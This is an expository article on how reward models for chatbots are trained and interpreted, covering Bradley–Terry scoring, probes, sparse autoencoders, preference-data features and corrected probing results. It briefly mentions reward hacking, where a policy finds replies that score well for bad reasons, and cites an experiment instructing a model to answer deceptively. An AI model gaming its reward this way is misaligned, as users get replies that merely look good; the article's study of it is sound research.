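# Interpretability of reward models and how precisely they encode human preferences

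## How a reward model scores a reply, and how its features can be read

A reward model is a neural network that takes a request and a reply and returns a single number, the score. To train it, companies that build chatbots have annotators compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, then adjust the network until the marked replies tend to score higher. A second network, the language model that will answer users, then learns to write replies that earn high scores. Interpretability researchers study the inside of the reward model to find which properties of a text raise or lower the score. These may include accuracy and clarity, but also length, hedging, a certain style, or agreement with what the user has just said.

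The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow written instructions), described it in three steps. The developers first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on example replies. Next they trained a reward model to predict which outputs their annotators would prefer. Then they used a reinforcement learning algorithm to gradually adjust the language model, called the policy in this step, towards replies with higher scores. Because the reward model stands in for the annotators here, training also pushes the policy towards replies that score highly because of quirks in the reward model.

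### From language model to reward head

The starting point is an ordinary language model. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each of its layers, a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are its activations; in a model with 8 billion parameters each may hold 4,096 numbers. A final output layer turns the last activation into probabilities for the next word. To make a reward model, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe, developers take that output layer off and put a reward head in its place. The head is usually nothing more than one weight vector w and one constant b. It takes the activation h at the last token, which can carry information about the entire request and reply, and computes

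r = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

The developers then train the head, together with the network beneath it, on preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same request with the preferred one marked. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, added a linear predictor to the last layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it on human preference pairs. It used one pass over the data and found that longer training did no better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a single pass as the most common practice, because further passes risk overfitting.

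### What a score means

Annotators supply choices, while the network must produce numbers. A statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two. Suppose every item has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that item A beats item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

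If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The loss on a pair is 1.31 if the network scores the preferred reply one point lower than the rejected one, 0.31 if it scores it one point higher, and 0.05 if it scores it three points higher. Pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further influence on its weights.

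Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The formula uses only the difference, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, and the constant can differ between requests. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that training on pairs therefore leaves each request with a free offset. A 4 for an answer about cooking and a 2 for an answer about tax law do not show that the first answer is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that such offsets do not change the best policy either, since a policy only chooses among replies to the same request. Scores are limited in this way because developers collect comparisons between replies to the same request. The theory in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) allows comparisons between replies to different requests, but *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are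 comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

The training loss does not constrain the offset, but in practice the offset can carry some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled rated replies to 378 requests and had six open reward models each select the 30 percent with the highest scores. Human ratings of the selected replies averaged 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from every score the average score of other, separately generated replies to the same request. This kept the order within each request, but the average rating of the selected replies fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained only on preference pairs, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their raw scores carried some information about which requests had received good replies. One plausible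 reason is that the network applies the same weights to every request. The Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee any such information, so how much a given reward model holds has to be measured.

Scores can also lose their meaning on texts unlike the training pairs. Interconnects' 2024 newsletter post *Why reward models are key for alignment* scored a sentence as it grew word by word. "I love to" got 2.17, "I love to walk" got −0.39, and "I love to walk the dog" got 2.31. The training data consists of finished replies, so presumably nothing in it determined what a fragment should score.

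### Where preferences can be lost

Several steps separate what people value from what a finished chatbot does, and each can lose or distort something.

Annotators judge replies under particular instructions and often in a hurry, so their preference labels do not always reflect what they value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward a confident reply even when it is wrong. Two careful annotators may also disagree.

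Annotators' recorded choices may not reveal the reasons behind them. If the preferred reply in a dataset is always both more accurate and longer, no analysis of that dataset can establish which property the annotators cared about, and more data of the same kind would not help. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) studies an idealised form of this problem. It asks when an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences would contain enough information to recover the reward function behind them, or one that leads to the same behaviour. The answer depends on how people turn their values into choices. For real, finite datasets, the selection of pairs also matters because it determines which distinctions a reward model can learn, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

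Training causes a further loss of precision, which can be described using two terms. The base objective is what training rewards directly, which for a reward model is agreement with the recorded comparisons. The represented objective is what the trained network's internal features reward or penalize when it scores a reply. In the imaginary dataset, a network that scores accuracy and a network that scores length both agree with every recorded comparison, so they do equally well on the base objective. Their represented objectives are different, but the difference shows only when a short correct reply is compared with a long wrong one. The underlying language model may influence which objective the network learns. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a reward model can inherit and amplify signals that the language model already encoded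 and that are unrelated to human preference.

Finally, the policy learns imperfectly from the scores. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policy may learn only part of what the reward model scores highly. The policy may also find replies that score well for bad reasons, which researchers call reward hacking.

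Different kinds of evidence apply to different steps, and it is easy to mistake a result about one step for a result about another.

| Step | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| From values to annotators' choices | Comparing the choices with an independent standard, such as checked facts or slower judgments |
| From choices to what the data can show | Statistics on the preference pairs: which properties vary separately, and which predict the choice |
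| From data to the represented objective | Reading and altering the reward model's activations; scoring pairs of replies that differ in one property |
| From the represented objective to the policy | Comparing the policy before and after training, or reconstructing a reward from its behaviour |

The most common test of a reward model is its accuracy on preference pairs held back from training, which measures success on the base objective. If the held-back pairs have the same gaps as the training pairs, we can't tell from high accuracy which objective the model represents.

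### Reading features from activations

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe, the oldest of the tools for looking inside a network. To test whether a network represents hedging, a researcher collects one layer's activations on thousands of replies, labels each reply as hedged or not, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. The classifier consists of a weight vector and a threshold. If it does well on new replies, hedging can be decoded from that layer.

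A probe can do poorly even when the information is present. The 2016 paper noted that a later layer cannot hold more information about the input than the layer before it, yet linear classifiers worked better on deeper layers because the network had put the information into a more convenient form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates information that is present from information that a linear probe can decode. The main weakness of probes is that they can also do well on information the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that play no part in later computation, and a probe picks those up just as readily.

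A probe also needs someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ + a constant vector

The number fᵢ measures how active feature i is in the text, and it is zero for most features. Training brings the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Zhang and colleagues used a dictionary with 16 features for every number in the activation, and kept only the most active features, 3 for every 64 numbers. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that gives 65,536 features, with 192 active at once. To find out what a feature stands for, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it and writes a label.

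Both the rebuilt activation and the feature's label can be wrong. The rebuilt activation is never exact. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured a normalised squared error of 0.21 (zero is perfect) for the autoencoder they used on a language model. The label is guessed from examples, and Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work in which features selected as signs of reasoning often turned out to track particular words. In a reward model, the small part of the activation that the autoencoder drops may also be the part the head uses. Beigi and colleagues address this by adding a second term to the training loss, which penalises errors along the direction w.

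Putting the sum into the formula for the score gives the central equation of this field:

r ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + constant

The quantity w·dᵢ is the effect of feature i, the amount by which one unit of it moves the score. It is the same for every text. The constant absorbs b and whatever the constant vector adds. Take an invented reply with three active features, and set the constant to zero:

| Feature | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
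|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanation | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Hedging | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.1 |

Only differences between scores matter, so the split is informative when compared with that of a second reply. Suppose the second reply explains and hedges exactly as much as the first but does not agree with the user. It scores 0.6, which is 0.5 lower, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first reply is 62%. Explanation contributed the most to the first reply's score, but it cancels in the comparison because it contributed equally to both, and agreement accounts for the whole difference. A feature that reflects only the topic of the request cancels in the same way.

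The equation applies most directly to an autoencoder trained on the last activation, just before the head. For an earlier layer, w·dᵢ measures the feature's direct effect on the score and omits its effects through the layers in between.

### What the score uses

At the last layer, w·d shows exactly how the head uses a feature with direction d. If d is at right angles to w, then w·d is zero and the feature has no effect on the score, even if a probe can detect it perfectly. No such calculation is available at earlier layers, because later layers may use, transform or drop the feature.

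Attribution is the approach to the question that takes less computation. The feature equation is one form of it, and another divides the score among the parts of the network. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, builds its last activation by addition. In each layer, an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, each add a vector to a running total. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library that adapts these methods to reward models, multiplies each of those vectors by w to get each block's contribution to the score. A network with 32 layers has 64 such contributions. They add up exactly to the score if the rescaling step before the head is treated as fixed, as it is here. The weakness of attribution is that it measures only what a block adds directly to the total, and misses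 the block's effect on later blocks. A block in the second layer may contribute almost nothing directly even though everything after it depends on its output.

Ablation and patching test whether a reward model's score depends on a component or feature by changing it. In ablation, a researcher sets a component's output to zero, or subtracts a feature, and runs the rest of the network to see how the score changes. In patching, the researcher replaces the component's output with the value it had on another text. Preference pairs work well for patching because they supply that second text. Patching an activation from the rejected reply into the preferred one tests whether the original value was necessary for the high score, and patching in the other direction tests whether the preferred reply's value is sufficient to raise the low score.

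This is stronger evidence than attribution, whose ranking of components failed to predict the results of patching in Nadaf's small test. But it is slower. For a reward model of 8 billion parameters on one graphics processor, Nadaf reports about ten seconds per pair for attribution and about thirty minutes for patching all 64 blocks. Removing a component that the score normally depends on may also change nothing if another part of the network can do the same work. The main weakness is that an altered activation may be one that no real text would produce, so that the change in score reflects a network that is not working normally. With a language model, researchers can check that the output is still sensible. A reward model returns a number even when it is malfunctioning, so researchers need another check. Nadaf's library, for instance, flags patched activations that lie far from those of ordinary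 preference data.

Tiwari and colleagues give the clearest example of how far the information readable in a model can differ from the information the model uses. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively. They then used a sparse autoencoder to rank features by how closely each lined up with a probe that could tell true statements from false ones, and separately by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings reversed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that were high only in the probe ranking and 1% for 16 random features. However, the features that were high only in the probe ranking shifted the probe's output about five times as much as the shared ones.

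The features on both lists predictably had more effect, since the researchers had chosen them partly because the answer was sensitive to them. The 6% figure is more informative because it shows the small effect of closeness to an accurate probe alone. It comes from one language model and one task, and a reward model might behave differently.

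## What preference data reward: features that predict the human choice

A reward model learns from preference pairs, so researchers can find out some of what it is likely to favour by studying the pairs instead of the network. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder on seven datasets to find properties of replies that predict which reply people chose.

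A preference is measurable if it concerns a property that differs between the two replies in at least some pairs. It is expressed if that property also predicts the annotators' choice. If the two replies to each request always reflect the same values, whether secular or traditional, annotators never choose between the two outlooks, so developers can't tell from the labels which one annotators favour. Measurable preferences depend only on the requests and replies, so developers can check them before paying for any labels.

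### From pairs of replies to named features

The method starts with an embedding model, a network that turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Movva and colleagues embedded both replies in each pair, subtracted one vector from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences, separately for each dataset. Each autoencoder had only 32 features, of which an average of four were active for any pair. Using more features mostly produced duplicates, because two replies to the same request differ in fairly few ways. A feature's value is positive when the first reply has more of the property it represents and negative when the second does.

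To name a feature, the researchers showed a language model five pairs of replies with large values for that feature and asked how the replies differed. A second language model, given only the name, then judged which reply in each of 300 other pairs had more of the named property. The researchers dropped the feature if these judgments did not correlate significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features passed this test in a typical dataset.

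The last step is a logistic regression of the human choice on each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Annotators in many datasets favour longer replies, and the length term keeps that preference from being attributed to other features. A large β still shows only a correlation, so the feature may not have influenced the annotators, but a reward model can learn it anyway.

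The embedding model is general-purpose, so these features describe the data. A reward model trained on the same pairs may or may not represent them.

### What people chose in seven datasets

LMArena collects votes from users of a public website that compares chatbots. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, crowdworkers compared replies for helpfulness or harmfulness. In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators held conversations about values. The Reddit data treat upvotes on comments as preferences. The remaining two datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, and the mixture used to train the Tulu 3 language models. Movva and colleagues removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, so their results have little bearing on how much annotators value accuracy.

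The researchers also trained ordinary reward models with 3 billion parameters and compared them with the features on five of the datasets, to see how much of the choice the features capture. They measured AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair won by the first reply above a random pair won by the second. The reward models averaged 0.766 and the features 0.672, where guessing gives 0.5.

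The features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on average, but 93% on LMArena and only 30% on HH-RLHF. Most of the shortfall on HH-RLHF arose before the autoencoder was applied. The reward model scored 0.789 there, a predictor using the full embeddings 0.647, and the features 0.587. The embeddings covered only the replies, and some of the missing signal may depend on how a reply fits its request. Adding terms that combine the reply and the request raised the predictor's score from 0.647 to 0.674, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

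The table lists some of the strongest or most informative features. Changes are in percentage points, with length held constant. The last column shows the share of pairs in which the replies differ on the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
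| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
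| Tulu 3 | Uses coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |

The changes compare pairs in which the first reply has the feature with pairs in which the second does. Since the order of the replies is random, a change of −31 points means that a reply that refuses wins roughly 35% of the time against one that does not.

Some preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, hold across nearly all datasets, while others reverse from one dataset to another. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs of replies from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be chosen on Reddit and LMArena and less likely on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but hurt more than any other feature in PRISM. Developers often train reward models on mixtures of such datasets, in which the labels conflict and nothing indicates which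 group a user belongs to.

The penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment probably reflects annotators' dislike of irrelevant advice. Hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators place themselves at the centre or on the left politically. In the pairs that the researchers examined, sustainability was irrelevant to the question. For example, someone asked what to wear to a formal event, and the losing reply recommended renting or thrift shopping for the planet's sake. A reward model could still learn from this correlation to penalise sustainability itself.

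### What happened when the labels changed

Movva and colleagues used the LMArena penalty on refusals to test whether a feature found in the data shapes a reward model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the LMArena pairs and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from random choice, so it had evidently learned to score unsafe replies above safe ones. The researchers then swapped the preferred and rejected replies in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, such as mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

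This is better evidence than the regression because changing the labels changed the reward model. But the original labels weren't necessarily mistakes. Many of the pairs involve sexual or violent fiction that users had asked for, and those users did prefer the reply that supplied it. Movva and colleagues replaced the users' judgment with their own safety standard. Developers may have good reason to do this, but the retrained model is then less accurate at predicting what LMArena users would choose.

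### Target features and spoiler features

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined the scores of a finished reward model. It used the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF and two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, one from before training on HH-RLHF and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every text for 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which are the values the dataset's designers wanted a model to learn. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence and a positive tone, which a model might learn by accident.

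They then fitted the scores to the features:

r = αᵢ + Σ βₖtₖ + error

The number tₖ is 1 if the text has feature k and 0 if it does not. The constant αᵢ is the same for both replies in pair i, so it accounts for the effect of the request. The coefficient βₖ is the feature's imprint, the number of points by which the score rises when the feature is present and the other listed features stay the same. Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness, a target feature, from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where scores ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence, a spoiler feature, fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so eloquence still raised the score after training, but by less.

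An imprint on a spoiler feature is not always a fault. The 17 include breaches of privacy and sexually explicit content, which most designers would want the model to penalise. The regression also has the same weakness as the one above. If a property missing from the list correlates with harmlessness, the regression attributes that property's effect to harmlessness.

To test one kind of spoiler, Revel and colleagues had a language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive a text sounded had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. When the rejected reply became more positive, the odds that the reward model ranked the pair wrongly rose by about 12%.

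With 74% accuracy, the reward model scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on them. It was wrong both before and after training on HH-RLHF in 18% of all pairs, and went from right to wrong in another 8%. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Where it did find one, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that the reward model had right both times, but in only 34% of those that the reward model had wrong both times. In that second group, both models often favored the reply that the annotator had rejected.

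The annotator may have chosen badly in those cases, or two networks trained on similar text may share a bias. Their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. Revel and colleagues add that other language models did not always give the same labels as GPT-4 Turbo. Their reward model had 435 million parameters, and a larger one might well have fewer disagreements, but the labels would be the same.

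### Annotator disagreement as a ceiling

Annotators often disagree. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two annotators chose the same summary 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, agreement was 72.6% among the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. For HH-RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, about 63%.

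People often treat the agreement rate as the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. The real ceiling is usually somewhat higher. Suppose that a share q of annotators would choose the more popular reply in a pair. Two random annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A reward model tested on one annotator's label can do no better than back the popular reply, and it is right with probability q. If annotators agree on a share A of pairs overall, the best possible accuracy lies somewhere between

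A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For A = 72.6%, this puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%. The lower end applies if annotators are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper end if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. OpenAI's reward model scored 72.4% on annotators whose choices it had trained on and 69.6% on new ones, so it may have been close to the ceiling or more than ten points below it. Developers can raise the ceiling by collecting several labels per pair. In OpenAI's summarization data, taking the most common of three labels increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

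Some of this disagreement reflects differences in taste or in how annotators read the request, rather than carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples they examined by hand, differences in length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements respectively, while factual or other errors in the replies played a part in only 14% and 24%. Many requests were also ambiguous, and each reply answered a reasonable reading. Annotators differ over formatting too. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment annotators strongly favour lists on average, but an estimated 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

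For this reason, estimates of outright label noise need care. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%. If 39% of labels were random mistakes, no reward model could be expected to match more than 61% of fresh labels. The small OpenAssistant model matched 74%, though on its own training pairs, so the estimate probably includes more than random mistakes.

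### Errors already in the data

If an annotator preference predicts the labels, it is part of the base objective, and a reward model that learns it has made no error of its own. Anthropic's 2022 reward model is an example. It scored the better reply higher in 86% of comparisons written to an independent standard of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It was confidently wrong three times, each time scoring a polished, misleading reply above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it scored an account of American presidential elections with the wrong number of electors above a reply that admitted not knowing.

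*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that the reward model made the mistake because the replies were unfamiliar. People had written them, and the model had trained only on replies from language models. A simpler explanation is that it learned the mistake from its labels. The researchers did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with dead links. Replies that express uncertainty also lose in HH-RLHF, as the table shows. Even a model that fitted those labels perfectly could make the same mistake.

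Whether such labels are wrong depends on their purpose. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes as treating their judgments as evidence about the right answer. On that view, a vote for a false but confident reply is an error. If the aim is instead to give users what they choose, LMArena's votes against refusals are correct by definition.

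Missing variation and disagreement that no single score can capture are also faults of the data, but the network can add errors too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's label, not just the majority's, and the score gap between replies was still about as large in contested pairs as in pairs where annotators agreed. The sustainability penalty could become another such error, because the pairs behind it mostly concern requests to which sustainability is irrelevant. They don't show how a reward model should score a reply about sustainability when the user has asked about it.

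## Can human preference be read from a language model never trained as a reward model?

Developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on a lot of text in which people praise, correct and argue with one another. The language model may therefore represent much of what separates a good reply from a bad one before any training on preference pairs. Reward training would then mostly have to find the right weights for existing features, rather than build the features too.

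Researchers test this by freezing a language model, recording its activations on both replies in many preference pairs, and training a small probe to pick the preferred reply. The simplest probe is linear and gives each activation vector h the score w·h, where w is a learned weight vector. Trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, this probe amounts to a reward model in which only the head is trained.

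In *Q-Probe*, Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) used such a probe to choose among a frozen language model's replies. The probe scored several replies to a request, and one was then drawn at random, with higher-scoring replies more likely to be chosen. The probe had only 4,096 weights, so training it took seconds. Its win rate was 6% higher than those of two methods that tune the language model itself, but GPT-4 was the judge, so the win rate doesn't measure how often the probe agrees with people.

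### Kirin's measurements on Ouro

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) measured how well probes could predict human preferences from the activations of a language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs every token through the same 48 layers four times. The preference pairs came from HH-RLHF, where the two texts in a pair share a conversation and differ only in the final reply. Kirin averaged the activations over the last 384 tokens of each text, trained probes on 32,000 pairs and tested them on 8,000 others.

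The paper's first version reported very high accuracy. Its third version, dated November 2026, withdraws those figures and replaces them with much lower ones.

| Method of picking the preferred reply | First claimed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads both replies (the "evaluator") | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between the replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Small neural network that scores each reply separately | not tested | 64.9% |
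| Choosing the longer reply | not tested | 51.8% |

The corrected figures are accurate to within about one point, apart from differences in the pairs. The evaluator's pairs come from HH-RLHF's own test set of 8,552. All three readers do better than chance and a rule based on length. A regression on differences in length and activation vector size reached only 52.9%, so the linear probe isn't merely measuring those. It could still use length less directly, which Kirin did not test.

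Each of the original errors produced a plausible number and could recur in any study that tests a probe on preference pairs.

### A bonus for whichever reply comes first

The evaluator takes two replies and returns one number, s(A, B), which is positive if it favours the first reply. Kirin swapped the order at random during training, but in the first version's test the preferred reply always came first, and every positive score counted as correct. An evaluator that always chose the first reply would have scored 100%.

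Running each pair in both orders separates the two influences:

content part = ½ [s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order part = ½ [s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

The order part, a bonus for whichever option comes first, averaged +1.26. Suppose people preferred A but the evaluator wrongly favours B on content, with a content part of −0.4. With A first, the score is −0.4 + 1.26 = 0.86, which is positive, so the old test counted the wrong judgement as correct. With B first, the score is 0.4 + 1.26 = 1.66, which favours B. Subtracting the second score from the first and halving the result gives the content part, −0.4, so a test that uses both orders records the judgement as an error.

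On the full test set, the evaluator scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In about three quarters of the pairs it chose the first reply in both orders. The first version had also reported a puzzling rise and fall in accuracy over five passes through the training data, and credited a well-timed learning-rate schedule for the peak. Kirin tested all five saved copies again:

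| Passes through the data | Preferred reply always first | Both orders | Average first-position bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The supposed peak was the bonus growing and then disappearing. Accuracy on content hardly changed.

The first version's check for order effects could not have detected the bonus. Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders, which seemed to show that the evaluator followed the content. But adding the same constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. A standard reward model doesn't have this problem, because it scores each reply without seeing the other.

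### Training pairs that reappear in the test

The linear probe's 84.5% had a different cause. The first version made two rows from every pair, the difference h(A) − h(B) with one label and its negative with the opposite label. It then split the data by row, so one row from a pair could go into the training set and the other into the test set. Negating the input to a linear probe without a constant term negates its score, so if the probe classified one row correctly in training, it was certain to classify the other correctly in the test.

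The same kind of leak pushed another result below chance. Kirin had trained a second linear probe to label each reply on its own as preferred or rejected, and it was right only 21.75% of the time. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair had been in the training data with the opposite label. The two texts are identical up to the final reply, so the probe tended to repeat the label it had learned for the other reply, which was always the wrong one. The first version presented this failure as its main evidence that the model encodes preference as a comparison and not as a property of each reply.

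The fix is to keep both replies from a pair on the same side of the split. After that change, the probe labelled 54.9% of single replies correctly. When Kirin used its scores to rank the two replies in each pair, accuracy rose to 60.8%. One likely reason is that much of any score reflects the conversation, and most of that effect cancels out between two replies to the same request.

### Replies that never reached the model

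The second version of the paper fixed both errors but had a new one that made accuracy too low. It kept only the first 384 tokens of each text. In HH-RLHF the replies come last, so for 615 of the 8,000 test pairs this removed everything that differed between the two texts. Another 34 pairs were identical to begin with. The probe gave both texts in each of these 649 pairs the same score, and the test counted every tie as a mistake.

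This produced an accuracy of 56.5% for a probe on the activations from all four runs through the layers. Counting each tie as half right, as a coin toss would be on average, gives 60.6%. The third version, which keeps the end of each text and drops the beginning, also gives 60.6%. A probe on the activations from the last run alone reaches the 61.5% in the table.

These figures are for a fine-tuned model, so they do not quite show what pretraining alone provides. Kirin tested the base model, Ouro-2.6B, only under the second version's rules, where it scored 55.5%. That is one point below Ouro-Thinking under the same rules, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The 649 identical pairs would tie under either model, so half credit for ties would raise the base model's score to about 59.6%. Most of the readable signal was therefore probably there before fine-tuning.

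### A property of each reply, or a comparison?

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each reply its own score, but people might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of separate scores can reproduce.

The first version claimed that a probe on differences could show which kind of preference the language model represents. It can't, because

w·(h(A) − h(B)) = w·h(A) − w·h(B)

Applying a linear probe to the difference between two replies' activations is the same calculation as scoring each reply separately and subtracting the scores. A linear probe that succeeds on differences therefore also succeeds at scoring single replies. Kirin's two linear probes differ only in how training chose the weights, w. On the last run's activations, their accuracies on the same pairs differed by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

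This identity need not hold for a nonlinear network. Kirin trained one small network to score each reply separately and another to read both replies together, along with the difference and elementwise product of their activations. The second network could in principle learn circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. It scored 65.6%, against 64.9% for separate scoring. The 95% interval for its lead runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, which is inconclusive under a rule Kirin set before training either network. In a further comparison using all four runs, the second network scored 0.3 points lower than separate scoring, and in another using a different fine-tuned Ouro, the difference was 0.0 points.

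Scoring replies one at a time seems to lose little accuracy on HH-RLHF, which is mildly reassuring for developers. However, both networks in the main comparison did best at the smallest size and the strongest penalty on large weights that Kirin tried, so a wider search might have given a different result.

### How good is 61.5%?

To judge the probe, we need to know how well a fully trained reward model does on HH-RLHF. In the first version, Kirin claimed that the evaluator beat reward models, giving their range as 72–75%, but has since withdrawn the comparison. Two earlier results help. The small OpenAssistant model scored 74% on its own training pairs, and Movva and colleagues' reward model had an AUC of 0.789. That AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 71% if the score differences form two bell curves of equal width, one for pairs where the first reply won and one for pairs where the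 second did.

A fully trained reward model therefore probably scores in the low seventies. If so, the linear probe improves on guessing by roughly half as much as a reward model does, and the network that scores each reply separately improves on it by about two thirds as much. The comparison is rough because Movva and colleagues left out requests with objectively correct answers, and because Kirin's averaged activations may be harder to read than the final-token activation that reward models use.

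By the same conversion, the AUC of 0.647 for Movva and colleagues' full text embeddings corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%, close to the linear probe's. So the probe's success is weak evidence that Ouro represents human preference as such. Ouro's activations presumably encode whether a reply refuses, hedges or sounds rude, as any good numerical description of the text would. The probe then learns from the 32,000 human labels how much weight to give each property. We also don't know whether Ouro uses the direction the probe found, since Kirin did not alter the activations to see what would change.

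### Labelling a large dataset with a small probe

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes on pretrained models from three families, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and on versions already tuned on preferences. On HH-RLHF, the probes scored 57.7% to 61.5% on the pretrained models and 57.7% to 61.0% on the tuned versions, so tuning made little difference.

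Their probe scores each reply separately, so it can't give a bonus to whichever reply comes first. They set no length limit for HH-RLHF, so probably no replies were missing. They don't say whether they split the data by pair, but their results are close to Kirin's corrected figures and show no sign of a leak.

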